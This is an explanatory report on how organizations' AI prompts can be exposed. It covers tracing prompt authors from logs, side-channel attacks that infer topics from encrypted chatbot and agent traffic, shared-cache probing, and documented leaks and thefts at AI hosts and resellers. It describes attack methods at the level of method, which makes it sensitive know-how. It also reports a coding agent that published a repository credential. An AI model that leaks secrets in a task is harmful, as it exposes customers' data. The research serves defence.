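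These figures probably overstate the danger to people who are careful. Somebody who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say so. In most of the tests, moreover, every person had a true match among the candidates. Someone with a real log often won't know whether the target is in it. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

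Precision = π·T / (π·T + π·M + (1 − π)·F)

Here π is the share of searches for which a true match exists. Among those searches, T is the share that return the right match and M is the share that return a wrong one. F is the share of searches with no true match in which the method still returns a name.

A method might name the right person in 50% of searches that have a true match, name the wrong person in 5% of them, and name someone in 1% of searches that have no match. If every search has a true match, its precision, the share of its guesses that are right, is 91%. If only one search in a hundred has one, precision falls to about 32% (0.005/0.0154). An attacker can compensate by guessing only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could keep 90% precision even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, but it would then identify only about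 9% of the people who had one.

Anthropic published a set of interviews, with identifying details removed, in which people described how they use AI at work. These interviews are closer to prompts than forum posts are. Two teams tried to identify the people interviewed. Lermen and colleagues' agent named 11 of 33 scientists who had talked about their research, and the team judged nine of the names correct. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in other occupations, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. No list of the true identities exists, so neither team can be sure how many people it got right or missed.

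To get around this, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47 to 48% of these people. In six of the set-ups that could search the web, 89 to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. Three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training. Someone who stole a log could therefore run part of the attack on their own machines, without sending revealing queries to a search engine. When names were masked in a sample of interviews that models could already trace, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

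The gap between 3.4% and 48% arises because Wen and Li based their artificial interviews on people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves, whereas Anthropic's interviewees were a broader mix. Most companies are more like the Reddit group, because they want customers to find them and publish a great deal about what they do.

### Tracing prompts to their authors

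Prompts are much shorter than most of the texts in this kind of research. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, found that a user writes about 50 words in a typical conversation, compared with 335 for a blog post in an earlier study. They tested whether a provider could recognize a customer who switches to an anonymizing service, which forwards prompts without the customer's account or network address. The provider can compare the new prompts with older ones it still has under the customer's real account.

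The study used real conversations from WildChat, which contains general chats with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat, which contains developers' sessions with coding agents. The newest quarter of each collection served as the anonymous prompts. The attack converted every conversation into an embedding and, in its simplest form, assigned each anonymous one to the owner of the most similar older conversation.

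The attack correctly traced at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of the coding-agent users and up to 10% of the general chat users. Random guessing succeeded for at most 5% and 1%, respectively. Pham and colleagues got the coding result even after deleting file paths, web addresses, usernames and the names of code repositories. A log that still contained any of these would be easier to trace. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made little difference.

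The result is imprecise because only about 30 coding users were both in the anonymous set and known to the attacker, so one person more or less moves it by about three percentage points. The attack also produced false matches for up to 10% of the users the attacker had never seen. It counts as a success if it traces just one of a user's conversations, and the average coding user had 27. That may be the right standard for an organization, though, because the one traceable prompt could be about a takeover.

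### From one person to a whole company

No one in these studies tried to name a company from its prompts. Pham and colleagues came closest, since they treated a code repository as the author where no username was available. The Imperial College team that tested Anthropic's summaries also recognized an open-source project from its wording. Applying the results for individuals to companies is therefore partly guesswork, but there are good reasons to expect some differences.

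The number of candidate organizations is often small. A pump maker that obtains a rival's log can tell from the first few prompts that the author makes pumps, and it has perhaps five serious competitors. In Lermen and colleagues' tests, recall at 90% precision was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. With five candidates, the mention of the Ohio plant might be enough to identify the company.

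A company's project names, part numbers, abbreviations and code naming conventions can also stay in use for decades and are shared by many people, whereas an employee's writing style stops appearing in new logs when that person leaves. Former staff, suppliers and contractors know many of these terms, so the company's jargon is less private than it looks to employees.

Having many writers means having many chances to slip. If each employee has a 1% chance of writing something that an outsider can trace, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 employees does so is

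1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

But false matches accumulate in the same way. If the method mistakes 1% of other people for employees of this company, nearly every other firm with several hundred staff will produce at least one false match. A sensible searcher would ignore a single match and look for a company that matches several unrelated prompts.

Other things make a company harder to trace. Small firms often share network addresses with their internet provider's other customers, and requests sent through a router reach the model's host from the router, not the customer. Even among the biggest investors, Chen and colleagues matched fewer than two in five. Employees also use work accounts to plan holidays and help with their children's homework, and those requests reveal little about the employer. Automated traffic can hide the interesting requests, though it can sometimes be filtered out. Insider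 trading forms made up 56% of the investors' downloads from EDGAR, but only 7% once Chen and colleagues excluded addresses that fetched more than 3,000 filings a day.

The names that remain in a log may also belong to a company other than the one that wrote the prompts. The supplier's name appears in the purchasing analyst's contract at least as often as the manufacturer's. A law firm's prompts contain many details of its clients' affairs, so a reader might correctly identify a client without ever learning which firm wrote the prompts. The client's secrets are still exposed, through prompts it didn't write and might not know about.

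De-identification may not be designed to remove company names. When Wen and Li prepared their interviews, they deleted a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. That rule is reasonable for protecting the speaker, but in a prompt log it could leave the employer's name visible.

The risk also depends heavily on what replaces the customer's name. If a provider gives each customer a permanent number, as the SEC did with its three-letter codes, anyone who traces one prompt to a customer can identify all of that customer's other prompts. Using a new number for every conversation removes that link, but makes the log less useful for research on how customers behave over time. It is also an incomplete remedy, because conversations by the same author tend to resemble each other. Pham and colleagues tried to group conversations by author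 without knowing who any of the authors were. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 for coding sessions and 0.4 to 0.5 for general chats, while crude methods such as random grouping scored 0.1 to 0.3.

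## What can an observer learn from encrypted AI traffic?

An internet provider, a government with access to that provider's cables, or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network usually has only the encrypted traffic between an organization and its AI service, not the prompt logs. Traffic analysis means working out content or activity from the size, timing and destination of encrypted messages. AI services are unusually vulnerable to it, although the evidence so far comes from researchers' tests rather than detected attacks.

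### Why encryption doesn't hide length

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, scrambles a message but makes it only slightly longer:

ciphertext size = plaintext size + constant

The plaintext is the original message, the ciphertext is the encrypted one, and the constant is a fixed overhead. When a document is sent all at once, this reveals little more to an observer than its approximate size, such as 40 kilobytes.

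Chatbots reveal more because they send their answers in pieces. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services stream the answer, sending tokens as the model produces them so that the user can start reading. If each token travels in its own message, the observer gets a measurement for nearly every word.

Suppose the answer to the purchasing analyst's question begins "The supplier can terminate", each word is one token, a space counts as part of the word after it, and the constant is 100 bytes. The four messages are then 103, 109, 104 and 110 bytes long. By subtracting the constant, the observer learns that the tokens are 3, 9, 4 and 10 characters long.

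Many sentences fit any given set of lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the missing words are a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes almost 800,000 possible sentences. But AI assistants write predictably and often use stock openings, so the researchers trained a language model on GPT-4's answers to pick the most likely sentence for a given set of lengths.

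In a test on 10,000 responses, the model identified the topic of 53% of the opening sentences and reproduced 27% of them almost exactly. The paper's summary presents these figures as shares of whole responses, and other papers have repeated that. The success rate for whole responses was 38%. It was 28% for openings on topics the model hadn't been trained on, and about 18% when OpenAI's developer API sent tokens in pairs.

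The standard for success was also fairly low. In one case counted as a success, the model turned a sentence about alcohol's effect on liver function into one about its effect on sleep patterns. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about alcohol and health but would have been wrong about which effect. A similar error with company secrets could lead an eavesdropper to identify the wrong acquisition target.

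### Speed and shared caches

The timing of a response, like message length, can give an observer clues about its content, because some techniques that providers use to speed up models save more time on easy text than on hard text. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Accepted tokens go out in a burst, but when the large model rejects one, it has to resume from that point while the user waits.

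Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used the timing of encrypted responses to tell medical conversations from coding ones. On open-source systems, over 90% of their guesses were correct. Against ChatGPT and Claude, they could only tell certain messages apart or recognize the language the user was writing in. Hiding token lengths doesn't stop this attack, because it relies only on timing.

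A later study of speculative decoding, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, tested whether an observer could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Across four versions of speculative decoding, the attack identified the correct prompt 78 to 100% of the time when the model's answers varied little, and 24 to almost 100% of the time when they were more random. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Picking from a list of 50 is much easier than working out an unknown question, but some organizations send the same prompts every day, for instance through a tool with a fixed template.

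A third kind of attack doesn't require access to the network. To save work, a provider may cache its partly processed version of a recent prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the second reply faster. If customers share the cache, one customer can send a prompt and tell from the speed of the reply whether someone else recently sent one with the same beginning.

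Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 API providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They found it at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did this for an embedding model, but the OpenAI chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organization. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results.

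A cache attack can only confirm a guess. The supplier in the earlier example has its own copy of the contract, so it could in principle have checked whether anyone had recently submitted it to a service with a shared cache. It couldn't have read the analyst's question, and the check would have failed if the prompt had begun with anything other than the contract. Gu and colleagues also point to a slight risk when only members of one organization share a cache, because some members have information that others shouldn't see. An employee who suspects that a colleague is investigating them might be able to check the cache for a document that only the investigator would be using.

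### Whisper Leak

After Weiss and colleagues warned the companies in February 2024, most patched their services within a month. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an observer could still identify a conversation's topic without trying to recover its words. Their target topic was the legality of money laundering.

The researchers had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, on subjects like rainbows and coding bootcamps. They inserted extra spaces at random so that caching wouldn't affect the results, and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted answers. Then they trained three kinds of classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories, on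 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20.

As in the re-identification tests, the results are given as precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 100%.

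McDonald and Bar Or report scores above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their table has 17 models above 97% and 13 at 98% or higher. The discrepancy makes little practical difference. The best classifier scored 100% on Mistral Large and 71% on Amazon's Nova Lite, the hardest model to attack. Message sizes alone were enough for most models.

But these scores come from an artificial mixture in which 10,000 of the roughly 21,700 conversations recorded for each model were about money laundering. An internet provider watching real traffic might see one such conversation among many thousands, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the precision for a mixture of 10,000 unrelated conversations to every one on the topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision at 5 to 20% recall, and for eight of these the precision was still 100% at 50% recall. In its announcement of the research, Microsoft describes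 this as "no false alarms" and warns that a government could reliably identify people who ask about political dissent.

### What 100% precision means here

The data can't support so strong a claim. Lermen and colleagues' formula for precision reduces here to

Precision = *R* / (*R* + *N* × *F*)

where *R* is the recall, *F* is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, and *N* is the number of unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. With *N* at 10,000, even a tiny *F* ruins the precision, so everything depends on how many unrelated conversations the researchers used to measure it. The paper doesn't state the number, but its results imply one. For four models, it gives a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce exactly that:

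0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 10.5%

Other entries in the same table, 3.8% and 2.8%, are consistent with three and four false alarms, respectively. The figure 2,340 is almost exactly a fifth of 11,716, just as the 20 test phrasings are a fifth of 100.

So "100% precision" means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 attempts. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that *F* is zero. By a standard rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Here that is 3/2,340, or nearly 13 false alarms in every 10,000 unrelated conversations. At 20% recall, the precision would then be

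0.2 / (0.2 + 12.8) ≈ 1.5%

In that case, an observer would have to check about 65 flagged conversations to find one about money laundering. The true share of flagged conversations on that topic could be anywhere from 1.5% to 100%.

McDonald and Bar Or repeated the test five times with different random splits, but this helps only a little. Even if the classifiers had processed all 11,716 Quora questions without a false alarm, the same reasoning would guarantee a precision of only about 7%. To be confident of 90% precision at 20% recall, the researchers would have needed to test about 1.35 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

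McDonald and Bar Or warn that the figures extrapolate from their test set and that "conservative interpretation is warranted". Microsoft's announcement also includes an "important caveat" that the estimates are projections, limited by the volume and diversity of the data. Neither source indicates how far the precision might fall.

The unrelated questions may also have been too easy to tell apart from the target questions. A classifier that has learned to recognize answers about whether something is a crime could well flag a question about tax evasion. A random sample from Quora would contain few such questions, but a bank's legal department would send them regularly.

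The attack might still be useful to a surveillance agency. At 1.5% precision, a flagged conversation would be about 150 times as likely to concern money laundering as one picked at random. The attack also improved with more training data in a larger test on GPT-4o, and McDonald and Bar Or did not test conversations of several turns, which probably reveal more.

### Padding, batching and dummy messages

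Providers can disguise the traffic in three main ways. McDonald and Bar Or tested each on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because the defences worked relatively badly on it. They report the results as areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Defence | How it works | Before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds filler of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
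| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Injected packets | Mixes in dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of at least five removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% on them, so a provider would have to test batching on its own service before relying on it.

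Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its Azure service no longer practical, although a score of 92.9% looks like a poor defence. The results for unprotected models lend this view some support. GPT-4o on Azure scored 90% without padding, yet its estimated precision at 10,000 to 1 was only about 1%, even at 5% recall. A small drop from a near-perfect score can therefore greatly reduce precision when the topic is rare.

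Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies' software, introduced random padding in 2024 in response to Weiss and colleagues. After McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI added protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never replied. The published results all predate the 2025 fixes, so they overstate the risk to customers of the four companies that made them.

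A provider's padding may not protect a company that uses the model through another firm's product. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed how common AI applications send their answers. The chatbots run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic padded and batched their text. But many smaller firms rent a model and put their own chat window in front of it, and the usual software for building such windows passes the text on one token at a time. The padding protects only the connection between the provider and the smaller firm, so an observer can still see the token lengths on the connection from that firm to the customer's office.

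The researchers built a chatbot of this kind on an OpenAI model and sent it medical and legal questions, with ten possible topics in each field. From the encrypted traffic, they identified the right topic for 92% of the medical questions and 89% of the legal ones. They also tried to reconstruct the conversations, and report recovering about 70% of the information on average across the set-ups they tested. The attacker in these tests knew which application the victim used and had thousands of sample conversations on the same ten topics. Those conditions would be much less realistic for a general assistant, but they would be realistic for a narrow legal tool, and law firms and hospitals are the most likely buyers of narrow tools.

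### What agents give away

An agent sends many requests for each task, so its traffic forms a longer pattern than a chatbot's. Searching the web, running code and drawing a picture each take a typical amount of time and move a typical amount of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used these patterns to identify 50 specialized agents, with about 87% accuracy when the user was certain to be using one of the 50. They then guessed each person's line of work from the mix of agents that person used. For 69% of 49 real participants, the correct occupational group was among their top three guesses out of 12 groups, compared with 25% by chance. An outsider could use the same method to learn that a company with no known interest in medicine had started using an agent for medical literature.

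*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents that divide up a task. The teams worked on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, bug fixing and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time from the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model. With only one agent's traffic, it was right 67 to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organized. It was still right more than half the time when it had only the timing and order of the messages and no information about their sizes, so padding alone wouldn't hide what a team of agents is doing.

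The results were weaker for ordinary chats. The classifier sorted new prompts into six categories, such as coding or summarizing, with about 67% accuracy according to the detailed results, though the paper's abstract gives 76.7%. The agent tests all used one small model on the researchers' own server, and every task was one of the ten kinds. When the classifier was trained on teams organized one way and tested on teams organized another way, its accuracy fell to 52%. Companies don't tell outsiders how they organize their agents, so 52% is probably the better guide to what an observer could achieve.

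Research agents also expose the websites they visit, which are more explicit clues than rhythm. Encryption hides which page a visitor reads, but the name of the site usually travels unprotected at the start of a connection. If the manufacturer's planning team asks an agent whether castings could come from a new plant in Mexico, the agent might visit the websites of the Mexican customs service, several industrial parks near Monterrey, two freight companies and a firm of labour lawyers, all within a few minutes. An observer could infer the subject of the research from those names without seeing the prompt. Running the model in-house doesn't prevent this, because the agent still has to visit the sites.

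*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a list of the sites an agent visits reveals. The agents visited an average of 65 to 144 different sites, depending on the set of questions. The attacker first ran an agent on other questions and recorded the sites it visited. The attacker then gave a language model five of these lists with their matching questions and asked it to guess the question behind a new list.

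Another model scored how well the guesses matched the real questions, from 0 to 1. On the main test set, the guesses scored 0.77 for the question's goal, 0.74 for the kind of source it needed and 0.52 for its subject. On a harder set, the scores were 0.59, 0.62 and 0.43. So an observer would often learn that the planning team was comparing countries for a factory but might get the product wrong.

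These scores are hard to interpret because a poor guess doesn't score zero. When the attacker could see only 2% of the sites (one or two per question), the guesses still scored 0.35 for the goal and 0.28 for the subject. The test also used just 20 questions. The attack's tolerance for missing data is more convincing, as the score for the goal stayed at 0.77 with 60% of the sites hidden.

Jeong and colleagues also found that most of the visits were unnecessary. When the agents used only a tenth of the sites, a model rated their reports almost as highly, and the attacker's score for the goal fell to 0.61. Telling an agent to consult fewer sites, and to prefer general ones such as Wikipedia, therefore reveals less with little loss of quality. A virtual private network (VPN), which carries all traffic through another company's servers, hides the sites from the local internet provider, but the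 VPN company can see them instead. If the AI provider's own servers do the browsing, the visits don't appear on the office network, but the AI provider can see all of them.

### An office with many users

In nearly all these experiments, the attacker watched one user, or one team of agents, at a time. Office staff usually share one or a few public network addresses, so an outside observer sees their traffic mixed together. None of the studies directly tested mixed traffic, but some of its effects can be inferred.

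The observer can no longer tell which employee is asking. This protects individual employees but does little for the organization, because the IP address can still identify the company, as it did for the investors in the SEC's download logs. A competitor that wants to know what the firm is planning may not care which analyst typed the question.

How much the mixing of employees' traffic helps depends on the attack. Two employees' chats normally travel over separate connections, which an observer can tell apart even when they share an address. Attacks on a single answer, such as Whisper Leak, should therefore work about as well on an office as on a home, unless the company sends everyone's prompts through a gateway that combines them into shared connections. Mixing makes a research agent harder to observe because the agent opens dozens of connections to different sites, and in a busy office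 the observer has to work out which of them belong to the same task.

Jeong and colleagues came closest to testing this when they tried a defence that ran decoy questions alongside the real one and mixed the visits together. One decoy cut the attacker's score for recovering the goal from 0.77 to 0.61, and five cut it to 0.57. Five employees doing unrelated research might have a similar effect. But unlike a decoy, another employee's question is also the company's business, so an observer who recovers it instead still learns something.

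An office also gives the observer many more conversations to count. Suppose a bank's staff ask an AI model 10,000 questions a day, and someone at the bank's internet provider runs a classifier on the encrypted traffic to flag questions about money laundering. If the classifier raises one false alarm per 2,340 unrelated questions, it raises about 4.3 a day. The bank then quietly opens an internal investigation, and its investigators ask ten questions a day about money laundering. At 20% recall, the classifier flags two of those questions. On any given day, the observer sees about six flags instead of four, which isn't enough to prove that anything has changed.

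Over 20 working days, however, the observer would expect about 85 flags without an investigation and 125 with one. If the false alarms are independent, their total should normally vary by only about nine (the square root of 85), so an increase of 40 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The observer still couldn't say which conversations were about money laundering but would have good reason to think something had changed at the bank.

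A real office's AI use varies more than this example assumes. A training course on financial crime would produce the same increase, and a new customer in a risky country might too. The observer must also have watched the bank for long enough beforehand to know its normal level. But the example shows why an observer can still learn something about an organization from a classifier with too many false alarms to identify one person's question, and why a counterintelligence exposure doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

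Someone inside the office can see more, because each computer's traffic is separately visible on the company's network equipment. Employers have legitimate reasons to use this. *ANT* (2026), a collection of agent traffic, is meant to help organizations check what their staff's agents are doing without reading the content, for example by recognizing risky behaviour. But an administrator with access to that equipment could use the same methods to watch the investigators.

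*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, lists the drawbacks of using encrypted traffic to detect them. An observer must be able to record traffic somewhere along its route and needs a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only probable and doesn't identify the program or the user. An administrator can usually record the traffic already and may well know who uses which computer.

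## How have prompts leaked or been stolen so far?

Prompts in readable form have leaked many times, and the most systematic evidence comes from an experiment in which Dragos planted fake secrets. HD Moore, the firm's chief research officer, published the results on November 19, 2026, in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. The paper reports thefts at three providers, resellers who read their customers' prompts, and privacy settings that made no difference.

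### Two million fake secrets

From July to November, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained canary tokens, fake secrets that appear in only one place and raise an alarm when anyone tries them. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists four kinds: keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud service AWS, passwords for remote computers, unique web links, and references to private code repositories. The AWS keys worked, but the accounts behind them were empty and recorded every attempt to use them.

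Dragos sent each secret key in one prompt to one provider, and the keys are too long to guess. Anyone who uses a key must therefore have read that prompt or a copy of it. Dragos can then look up when it sent the prompt, which model and router it chose, and whether it asked the provider not to store the prompt (zero data retention, or ZDR).

This doesn't show which company lost the prompt. A request may pass from a router to a reseller and then to the host that runs the model, and each company can read all of it. Comparing routes narrows down the suspects. Suppose somebody uses keys that Dragos sent to one host through two routers, but none that went through the same routers to other hosts. The leak is then probably at the first host.

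KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos traced the route each request took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. Dragos also sent slightly malformed requests. When a company rejects such a request, the company that forwarded it wraps the error message in its own and passes it back, so the final message shows the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system that it couldn't identify.

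The experiment could detect a leak only if someone tried a key or opened a link from a prompt, or if a system opened the link automatically. Someone who steals prompts to learn a company's plans has no reason to try the passwords in them, and a careful spy would avoid doing so. An unused key is therefore only weak evidence that nobody read the prompt. The experiment's count of leaks is a minimum, and it probably misses the readers who matter most for intelligence and counterintelligence.

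### Theft at three hosts

Attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July.

The largest theft took place in late October. During a few short windows, an attacker copied every request that Dragos sent to one host, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. An attacker who copied each request with a probability of 90% would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting all of 200 requests (0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰), so this one was evidently copying everything. The host was serving its ordinary customers at the same time. Dragos concludes that the attackers almost certainly copied real requests at all three hosts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

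Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers from the pattern of thefts that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived rather than reading a log of finished ones, but nobody has published the technical cause. If Dragos is right, a promise to delete prompts after answering them couldn't have protected those customers. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked ZDR.

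Thefts in short windows are easy to miss, which helps explain why Dragos needed so many prompts. If an attacker copies traffic for a total of one hour in a 720-hour month, a company that sends one canary token a day at a random time has only about a 4% chance that any of the 30 falls within that hour. A company that sends one every hour can expect one to fall within it.

The attackers tested some keys within hours. They then listed the files stored in the accounts, looked for more passwords, tried to switch on Amazon's hosted AI models, and tried to add users so they could get back in later. They made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the hosts at once, because someone used keys from both together from a single rented server.

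All this looks like ordinary crime, in which the thief wants accounts to use or sell. But the thief also had whatever else was in the real customers' requests, and could sell a takeover plan as easily as a password.

### Resellers who read the prompts

Prompts have also leaked without a break-in. On one open marketplace, which Dragos doesn't name, people offer to run a model for others, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers had switched on logging and collected the prompts they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, on a Mac in France, used passwords from two prompts to try to log in to Dragos's test machines, typing each attempt by hand.

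A customer could end up on this marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found a router that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there, and the operator told Dragos that the forwarding had since stopped.

The sellers Dragos caught seem to have been snooping for themselves, not reselling prompts as Rašić feared, but their case shows how easy it is to become a provider. A competitor could offer a popular model below cost and read the prompts that users send. It couldn't choose whose prompts it received, so it could collect secrets from whoever used the service but would struggle to target a particular firm.

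### The links that MiniMax opened

Moore's post also describes an unnamed Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked as no data collection or ZDR. The marking clearly didn't prevent this, although marked requests may have taken different routes, which could explain their higher share.

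The same system opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosts of the lab's models. Those hosts had apparently forwarded the requests. A customer might have picked an American host to keep its prompts out of China.

On November 26, Reuters reported that the lab was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarizes a notice that MiniMax had published two days earlier. MiniMax says that its security monitoring extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and opened some of them automatically. It accepts that some of these requests were marked ZDR. It has since deleted the stored links and switched the mechanism off on the forwarding routes it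 has confirmed. It says that, apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

This explanation is plausible for most of what Dragos saw, since email filters open links for much the same reason, but a scanner doesn't explain everything. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app owned by ByteDance. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy.

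This does not prove that a copy of the full prompt was stored, though KBY Technologies concludes that one was. The log of links that MiniMax admits to keeping would be enough to explain it. Perhaps staff investigating Dragos's complaint searched the log for those eight characters and shared what they found. Even if so, people were handling part of a customer's prompt more than three weeks after it arrived.

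A second episode is harder to explain. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing the Reuters story, reports that after the link-opening stopped on October 22, somebody tried to download private code repositories that Dragos had mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. MiniMax did not comment on the download attempts or the Feishu chat. The researchers also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the links, but couldn't confirm that anyone there had opened them. Deleting the stored links protects customers, but makes MiniMax's account harder for outsiders to check.

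### What OpenRouter did

The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that OpenRouter emailed its customers to warn them that third parties might have read prompts and completions. The email named MiniMax and advised customers to replace their keys. Someone or something had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them.

OpenRouter's public statement, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (November 22, 2026), announces that the company removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of these endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged. The rest lost the status as a precaution, so 125 isn't a count of proven failures. Endpoints must pass a check to regain the status. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method to run its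 own tests continuously and is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. It says the findings revealed no breach of its own systems.

Dragos hasn't named the three hosts that attackers stole from, and by December 1 OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers it removed. Neither firm has said that the hosts and the providers are the same three companies.

Dragos has an interest in alarming results because it sells security products and services, and the full title of Moore's post includes the claim that readers' AI supply chain needs canaries. Still, the companies it embarrassed have backed up important parts of the story. MiniMax admits opening the links, and OpenRouter gave up three suppliers. Atlas Cloud, an American reseller, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three MiniMax models on its platform as exposed.

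The bigger limitation is the sample. The leaks turned up mostly in the cheaper part of the market, where routers and resellers pass requests to many hosts running models that anyone can download. A company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic under a business contract has fewer companies handling its prompts. We also can't calculate a breach rate from the three breached hosts without knowing how many hosts Dragos tested and how thoroughly it tested each.

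### Logs left in the open

Together AI, a large host of such models, disclosed its own incident on November 21. Its *Security event* confirms that the incident involved some prompts customers sent in June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together had saved samples of requests to three models for software testing, mostly from four days between June 24 and July 14, and kept them in a private repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One of its AI coding agents then included a credential for that repository in code it published on GitHub, and an outsider used the credential to download the samples. The outsider also tested secrets found in the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

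Five of the stolen credentials were decoys that security researchers had planted. The dates also fit the mid-July theft that Dragos reported, so Together may well be one of the three hosts, but nobody has confirmed it. Regardless of who lost the credential, the stolen material was a separate copy for testing, so a customer who asked Together how long it keeps its ordinary logs might never have heard about that copy.

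Thieves don't always need a leaked credential to get prompt logs. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz thought others had probably found the database too, because it was so easy to find, but no theft is publicly known.

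302.ai, a platform that offers many companies' models through one account, had a similar leak. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that the platform had left a storage area open with 17.6 million files, or 22.7 terabytes. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), more than 144,000 of the files were chat logs containing personal information, and nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider accessed them. Those logs were less than 1% of the files, but Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, mentions business documents among the rest. The headline in Tech Times UK also refers to support logs about sex dolls, so a company's customer-service department may have leaked its customers' questions through its AI supplier.

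### Break-ins elsewhere

In November 2026, Fireworks AI, another company that runs models for other businesses, disclosed its second security incident. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incident exposed customer data and some chats with Notion AI, the assistant in the Notion workplace app. A firm that uses Notion might never have heard of Fireworks.

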